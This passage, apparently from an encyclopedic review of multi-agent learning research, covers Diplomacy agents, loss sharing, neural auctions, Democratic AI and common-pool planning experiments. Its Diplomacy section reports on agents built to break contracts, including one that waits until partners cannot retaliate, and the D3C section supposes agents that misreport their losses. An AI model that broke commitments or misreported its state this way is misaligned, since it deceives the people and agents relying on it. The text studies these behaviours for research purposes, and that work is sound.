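| One agent | Six DipNet | Six FPPI-1 | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
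| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three methods clearly beat DipNet. Anthony and colleagues wrote that FPPI-2 had the best win rate of the three against every opponent, but their figures show FPPI-1 well ahead against DipNet. FPPI-2 did best against the stronger opponents, and a group of six FPPI-2 agents was the hardest to beat.

The agents were still very vulnerable to exploitation. An opponent built for this purpose won up to 48% of its games against six of them, and training hardly reduced this figure. The tests were all between programs, so they don't show how the agents would do against people. The paper includes a contribution statement, which is rare among Tacchetti's publications. It lists him among those who designed and built the learning algorithm, the evaluation methods and the improvements to the network.

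### Contracts and agents that break them

Anthony and colleagues had warned that work on the full game, where players talk, might produce agents that manipulate others, and they proposed Diplomacy as a safe place to study this. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied it with a very restricted form of talk in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (*Nature Communications*, 2022). They stopped the agents from the 2020 work from learning further and let them make contracts. A contract is between two players and limits the orders each may give in one turn.

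Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace, in which neither player attacks the other's units or supply centres. It takes effect if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that improves its own chances. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each player may offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it made or received. Two players have a contract only if both choose the same one.

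An offer that favours the proposer too much will probably fail, so agents rank deals by the Nash bargaining solution. This picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without it:

$$(d_1-d_1^0)\,(d_2-d_2^0)$$

Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises their chances to 18% and 11% gives gains of 8 and 1 percentage points, with a product of 8. One that raises them to 14% and 13% gives a product of 4 × 3 = 12, so it ranks higher even though the total gain is smaller. The agents also simulate everyone's bargaining over several rounds to estimate what each side could get from a deal with someone else.

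When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break contracts. A "Simple Deviator" agrees to contracts but ignores them when it moves. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever another move looks better than the best move the contract allows. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

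The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent refuses all further contracts with a player who has broken one. A "Sanctioning Agent" goes further and, for the rest of the game, picks the moves that maximise its own chance of winning minus that player's. Refusing contracts considerably reduced the deviators' advantage. Sanctioning worked better, and when sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than deviators.

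The team also built a cleverer cheat, the "Learned Deviator", which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned the two thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each setting. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than its opponents, respectively. In the Mutual Proposal games where it broke a contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101. It won 53.1% of those games, but it broke contracts only when its position was already favourable, so that figure doesn't measure how much the breach helped.

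Punishment therefore made cheating rare here, but the arrangement is not fully stable. Sanctioning others hurts an agent's own results, and Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents have some incentive to stop. If enough of them stopped, breaking contracts would become advantageous again.

The contracts also make honesty simpler than it is among people. They are exact, and every player sees every move, so nobody can dispute whether a breach took place. Human players make promises in ordinary language, and these can be vague, conditional or cover several turns. They also mislead each other about their reasons and what third parties have said. The two protocols allow none of this. Even the deviators don't plan to deceive when they agree to a contract, since they negotiate exactly as the honest agents do and consider a breach only when it is time to move.

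These agents are not the state of the art in 2026. Meta's Cicero, which combines a dialogue module with strategic reasoning, had reached human-level performance in Diplomacy by 2023, when *AI Moral Enhancement* discussed it.

### Learning to share losses

Sanctions penalise selfish behaviour without changing the agents' goals. In *D3C* (2020), Gemp, McKee and colleagues, including Bachrach and Tacchetti, instead tried changing the goals by letting agents take on part of one another's losses.

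Their simplest example is a road network with four drivers. At first the drivers split evenly between two routes and each takes 65 minutes. Then a shortcut opens. Whatever the others do, each driver saves time by taking it, so all four take it and the journey grows to 80 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no driver can do better by switching alone, yet everyone is worse off than before the shortcut opened. The price of anarchy measures this waste by dividing the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible total loss, which here gives 80/65, or about 1.23. A value of 1 means that selfish play does not increase the group's total loss.

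In D3C each agent splits its own loss into shares, keeps some and assigns the rest to others. With three agents, the loss that agent 1 tries to reduce might be

$$f_1^A = 0.9f_1 + 0.3f_2 + 0.5f_3$$

so it keeps 90% of its own loss and takes on 30% of agent 2's and half of agent 3's. The shares of each loss add up to 1, which means that the total stays the same and agents can't make the problem disappear on paper. They start out almost entirely selfish, with 99% of their own loss.

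Nobody can compute the price of anarchy for a large game, because that requires knowing both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues derived an upper limit on it that covers only the next small step of learning and that each agent can estimate for itself. To reduce this limit, an agent keeps its shares fixed while its mixed loss is falling and changes them when the loss rises. In the version for reinforcement learning, the agent tries a random change in its shares for a while and shifts them in the opposite direction if its results get worse.

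On the road network with the shortcut, D3C brought the drivers close to the best possible total, while ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes. It also shortened the average journey on 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same problem. D3C was also tested in a game where two agents collect coins and each can take coins that give it a gain but cause the other a larger loss. The agents using D3C scored nearly as high as fully cooperative agents, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again.

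The most interesting result came from Cleanup, a game in which five agents eat apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. When agents were trained to maximise the group's total, three always ate while the other two cleaned and got nothing. D3C agents took turns cleaning and eating, and all of them ended with a positive score.

The method guarantees only that the total loss stays the same. Gemp and colleagues relied on experiments to show that joining leaves each agent better off, and the limit they derived applies only to outcomes near where the agents currently are. D3C also requires agents to broadcast their rewards, and its learning rule uses these reports without checking them. An agent that exaggerated its losses might get the others to work for its benefit, much as the deviators in Diplomacy gained from partners who kept their contracts.

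## Learning rules for groups of people: auctions, redistribution and stated views

D3C assumes that each agent reports its losses honestly. Mechanism designers assume that people will misreport whenever they benefit from it, and look for rules that make honesty the better choice. Unlike training a Diplomacy player to find good moves under fixed rules, this work involves setting the rules and anticipating how self-interested people will respond. Tacchetti and his co-authors did this in 2019 for auctions, where theory predicts what a rational bidder will do, and later for groups of real people, whose behaviour they had to measure.

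### Auctions that give money back

Suppose Ana and Ben submit sealed bids for an item worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana gains nothing by bidding 10, so she will try to bid just above Ben. If she guesses wrong and bids 6, the item goes to Ben, who values it less. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so Ana can bid 10, pay 7 and gain 3. Bidding 8 or 15 would give her the same result, and bidding below 7 would lose her the item. Ben can't gain by exaggerating either, because to win he would have to bid more than 10 and then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him.

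Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions*, worked with a general form of this rule that covers many items. Bidder $i$ pays

$$t_i = h(\theta_{-i}) - \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(k^*)$$

where $k^*$ is the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, $v_j(k^*)$ is its value to bidder $j$, and $h$ is any function of the other bidders' bids. Subtracting this payment from bidder $i$'s own value leaves the total value for the whole group, minus $h$. Bidder $i$ has no influence on $h$, so the best she can do is make the group's total as large as possible, and an honest bid does that. The standard version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, sets $h$ to the value the others would have obtained without bidder $i$. Ben would have obtained 7 without Ana and obtains nothing with her, so she pays 7.

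The auctioneer keeps that 7. This suits a seller, but a government that allocates radio frequencies may only want to get them to the firms that value them most, and would rather not take the firms' money. Refunding the money can give bidders a reason to bid dishonestly. If Ana and Ben split the price equally, Ben gets 3.50, and he could raise that to 4.50 by bidding 9. A rebate that depends only on the other person's bid gives neither of them a reason to bid dishonestly, but it may cost more than the auction brings in. For example, paying each of them half of the other's bid would cost 8.50.

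The 2019 team, which also included Marta Garnelo, Graepel and Bachrach, trained a neural network to set the rebates. The network never receives the bid of the person whose rebate it is calculating, so bidding honestly remains the best strategy whatever the network learns. Like a graph network, it can handle a varying number of bidders. Training reduces total payments and penalizes deficits and outcomes that leave a bidder worse off than if she had stayed away. In a second version, the network learns the whole of $h$ instead of a rebate on VCG payments.

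The researchers trained each network on 100,000 simulated auctions and tested it on 2,000 more. Most auctions had ten bidders competing for identical objects, for different objects of which each bidder could use only one, or for objects that might be worth more as a bundle. The version that learned $h$ cut payments by at least 60% compared with VCG, with no deficits. The rebate version gave back more, but occasionally paid out more than it collected. Both versions cut payments sharply when trained only on auctions with nine or eleven bidders and tested on auctions with ten. An ordinary network that took the bids as one flat list ran deficits more often, some as large as half of the VCG payments.

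The absence of deficits, unlike honesty, was shown only in experiments. The simulated bidders' valuations were drawn independently from simple probability distributions, and a network trained on them could give away too much money if real bidders' valuations were distributed differently.

No auction of this kind can return all the money in every case. The 2019 paper credits this result to the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, but *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 perspective article by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues in the journal *PNAS*, attributes it to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The earlier attribution is correct, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about voting and involves no payments. It states that any rule that uses people's rankings to choose among three or more possible outcomes either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

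### Democratic AI

The auction designers wanted to give each item to whoever valued it most, but people disagree much more about how to share wealth. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues therefore trained a system to find a rule that players would vote for. Tacchetti was the third of eleven authors, and the paper's 2022 preprint lists him among eight people responsible for the conception, analysis, investigation and writing. Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer, Botvinick and the Oxford psychologist Christopher Summerfield worked with him on this paper and on three that followed.

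In the experiment, four people play an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive an equal, smaller amount (or, in one condition, also 10). Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the players.

Take a round in which the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, which three simple rules would divide as follows:

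| Player | Coins received | Contribution | Equal shares | By contribution | By fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed. Player C, who gave nothing, finishes the round with 8.4 coins, while A, who gave everything, has 4.4. Sharing by contribution returns 1.6 coins for each coin, so everyone has a reason to give everything, but the rich player finishes with 13 coins and A with 6.4. The last rule adjusts for endowments by basing each player's share on the fraction of their coins they gave. It pays the rich player and B the same because both gave half. But the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 4.4, and would have done better to keep all 10.

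Koster and colleagues call these rules strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. They first observed how 756 people responded to the rules. Contributions fell over time when players received equal shares and rose when shares were based on contributions. Under the endowment-adjusted rule, the poorer players learned to contribute when endowments were unequal, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

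Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate people, using 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies. Each network received all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, and predicted what one player would contribute next. The pilots also showed that votes depended most on a player's payout relative to endowment. The virtual players therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

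$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ is the sum of a player's payouts under A, each divided by the player's endowment, and $s$ is 1.4. A coin paid to a player with 4 coins raises $R_A$ by 0.25, but a coin paid to a player with 10 raises it by only 0.1. Part of the learned rule's generosity to poorer players probably comes from this.

The researchers then trained a graph network to divide the fund so that it would win as many virtual votes as possible against the endowment-adjusted rule. That rule had beaten the other simple rules, and mixtures of them, in a simulated tournament. The network received only the current round's endowments and contributions. The researchers gave it no memory so that they could draw the finished rule as a simple map from contributions to shares.

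They tested the rule on new people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, in random order, with neither rule explained. The players then voted on which rule to use for four more rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so players had no reason to vote tactically. The learned rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against equal shares, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against sharing by contribution, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the endowment-adjusted rule. All three margins were statistically significant. The paper reports 2,508 participants for this experiment but 3,260 votes. The participant count probably leaves out the 776 people who voted on equal shares, since the paper's total for its first three experiments is exactly 776 more than the sum of their separate counts.

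The learned rule resembles the endowment-adjusted one, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. In the example round, B and the rich player would be close to that threshold. The added penalty did not help when the poorer players had only 2 coins each. In that case, the learned rule won 47.4% of the votes against the endowment-adjusted rule, which is not reliably different from an even split.

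The researchers also trained a second network on simulated players who rationally pursued their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, its rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human data. The team then trained 61 people for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 per vote. Among 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the network's rule (the preprint gives 63.3%). The human referees responded less than the network did to how much people contributed, and rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously.

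### Without hand-made rivals

In Democratic AI, the researchers had to choose a rival for the network to train against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), with Tacchetti as last author, removed this step by making each rule compete with a copy of itself. The process starts with a random rule. People play two games under it and vote for the one they preferred. Since the rule is the same in both games, the votes reflect only chance differences in how the games went, but these are enough to train a model of what people like. The network uses this model to improve the rule, new people play under the improved rule, and the cycle repeats.

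After seven cycles with 1,656 participants, the final rule looked much like the one from Democratic AI but had needed only about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3% of the votes against the endowment-adjusted rule, with a p-value reported as below 0.06, just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. Balaguer and colleagues wrote that people preferred it, which slightly overstates the evidence. Because the method exposes people to unfinished rules, the researchers consider it suitable only where that is safe.

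### Keeping a common pool alive

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025; preprint 2024) studies a pool that can run out, like a fishery, whereas the fund in Democratic AI starts afresh every round. A planner hands out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, up to 200 units, and an empty pool never recovers. This time the network had a memory and was trained to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, whether or not they liked the rule.

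In the first experiment, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds, 40 groups under each of four rules. When the planner shared the pool equally, people returned too little and the pool usually collapsed. When it shared the pool in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and so could never rejoin. Under that rule 60% of games lasted to the end, but none with all four players still taking part. Under an even mixture of the two rules, all four players were still taking part at the end of 30% of games. Under the learned rule 65% of games lasted to the end, more than half of them with all four players, and players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 is perfect equality) of just over 0.2 against just under 0.4.

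The network had learned to cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then bring them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers turned this into a formula that people can understand. A fraction $w$ of the pool goes out in equal shares and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

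where $R$ is the size of the pool. At 180 units only about 10% goes out equally, at 190 about 32%, and at 200 all of it. In a second experiment, people kept about as much under this formula as under the network, and more equally. A retrained network later beat the formula on the total but not on equality.

Players found the formula fairer and easier to understand than the network, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was not quite even, because the instructions explained how the formula worked but only what the network was meant to achieve. Players may therefore have preferred the formula partly because it was explained to them, which would still be a reason to use rules that people can explain. All participants came from the UK and the US. They could only return part of what the planner gave them, whereas real fishing crews decide for themselves how much to take.

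### Stated views and outside criticism

The *PNAS* perspective is the fullest statement of what Tacchetti and his collaborators think about this research. He is the first of its nine authors, who all took part in the writing, so its opinions are not his alone. Those opinions are also older than the June 2025 publication date suggests, because the journal received the article in November 2023.

In the perspective, Tacchetti and colleagues argue for studying real people partly because a simulation produced taxes that they doubt any electorate would accept. In the AI Economist, a project by another group, a network set taxes for simulated workers and arrived at rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. But learning from people is circular, because designers need a good model of human behaviour to find a rule, and they need the rule in operation to see how people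 behave under it. The perspective proposes alternating between the two, as HCMD-zero does, perhaps starting from a rule that would be ideal for rational players. In the HCMD-zero data, models fitted to early rules predicted behaviour less and less well as the rules changed, which shows that the problem is real. Alternating helps only if behaviour changes gradually, and Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that imitation can miss sudden shifts, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people own one.

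Participants who know that a network is learning from their choices may also behave in ways that push the final rule in their favour. The perspective offers no remedy for this. Protection against such gaming is the main thing lost in moving from auctions to voting games, because the auction network rewards honesty whatever it learns, while a rule learned by imitating people has no comparable safeguard.

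To keep majorities from overriding minorities, the perspective suggests choosing participants more carefully, selecting representatives by lot, or using better voting rules than a simple majority. Koster and colleagues had earlier proposed building protection for minorities into the training goal, and pointed out that the minority in their game was the rich player. The rule that favoured the poorer majority failed because the rich player could stop contributing, a defence that many minorities lack.

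The perspective acknowledges that votes give "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or elected leaders. Outside critics have made this criticism more strongly. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) argues that AI researchers call work on voting "democratic" with little regard for the word's political and historical meaning, and that they should engage with political philosophy. An article in *Communications of the ACM* makes the same complaint about Democratic AI by name. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* finds "strong, but often unstated assumptions about how democracy works" in the wider literature on using AI to combine people's opinions.

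The criticism of the name is fair, because players in the game never discuss the rules, propose one or stand for office, and they choose between two options that researchers have prepared. The criticism matters less for the experimental finding, which is about what people prefer after trying both options. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people deliberate as well as vote. The *Communications of the ACM* article accepts AI as a support for this, but objects to using it to replace the slow work of people dealing with one another.

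People may reasonably reject a policy that nobody can explain to them, so opaque rules raise a question of legitimacy. The perspective proposes publishing data and code and limiting the network, as Democratic AI did by withholding memory, but acknowledges that combining power with transparency is an unsolved problem. The common-pool study offers a more promising approach, in which the network searches and people then get a simple formula based on what it found. Sætra, in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, lists opacity among the recurring criticisms of AI in politics, along with the shift of power to private companies. The perspective's section on ethics doesn't discuss corporate power, although seven of the nine authors declared that they worked for Google DeepMind.

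Some critics fear an "algocracy", in which machines rather than voters make the rules. In response, the perspective describes the research as still largely a proof of concept, with rules that are not ready for use in areas such as wealth redistribution or public health, and presents experiments as a way to learn about the risks. Koster and colleagues had taken a similar position in 2022, describing Democratic AI as a research method and leaving the decision to adopt any policy to elected representatives.
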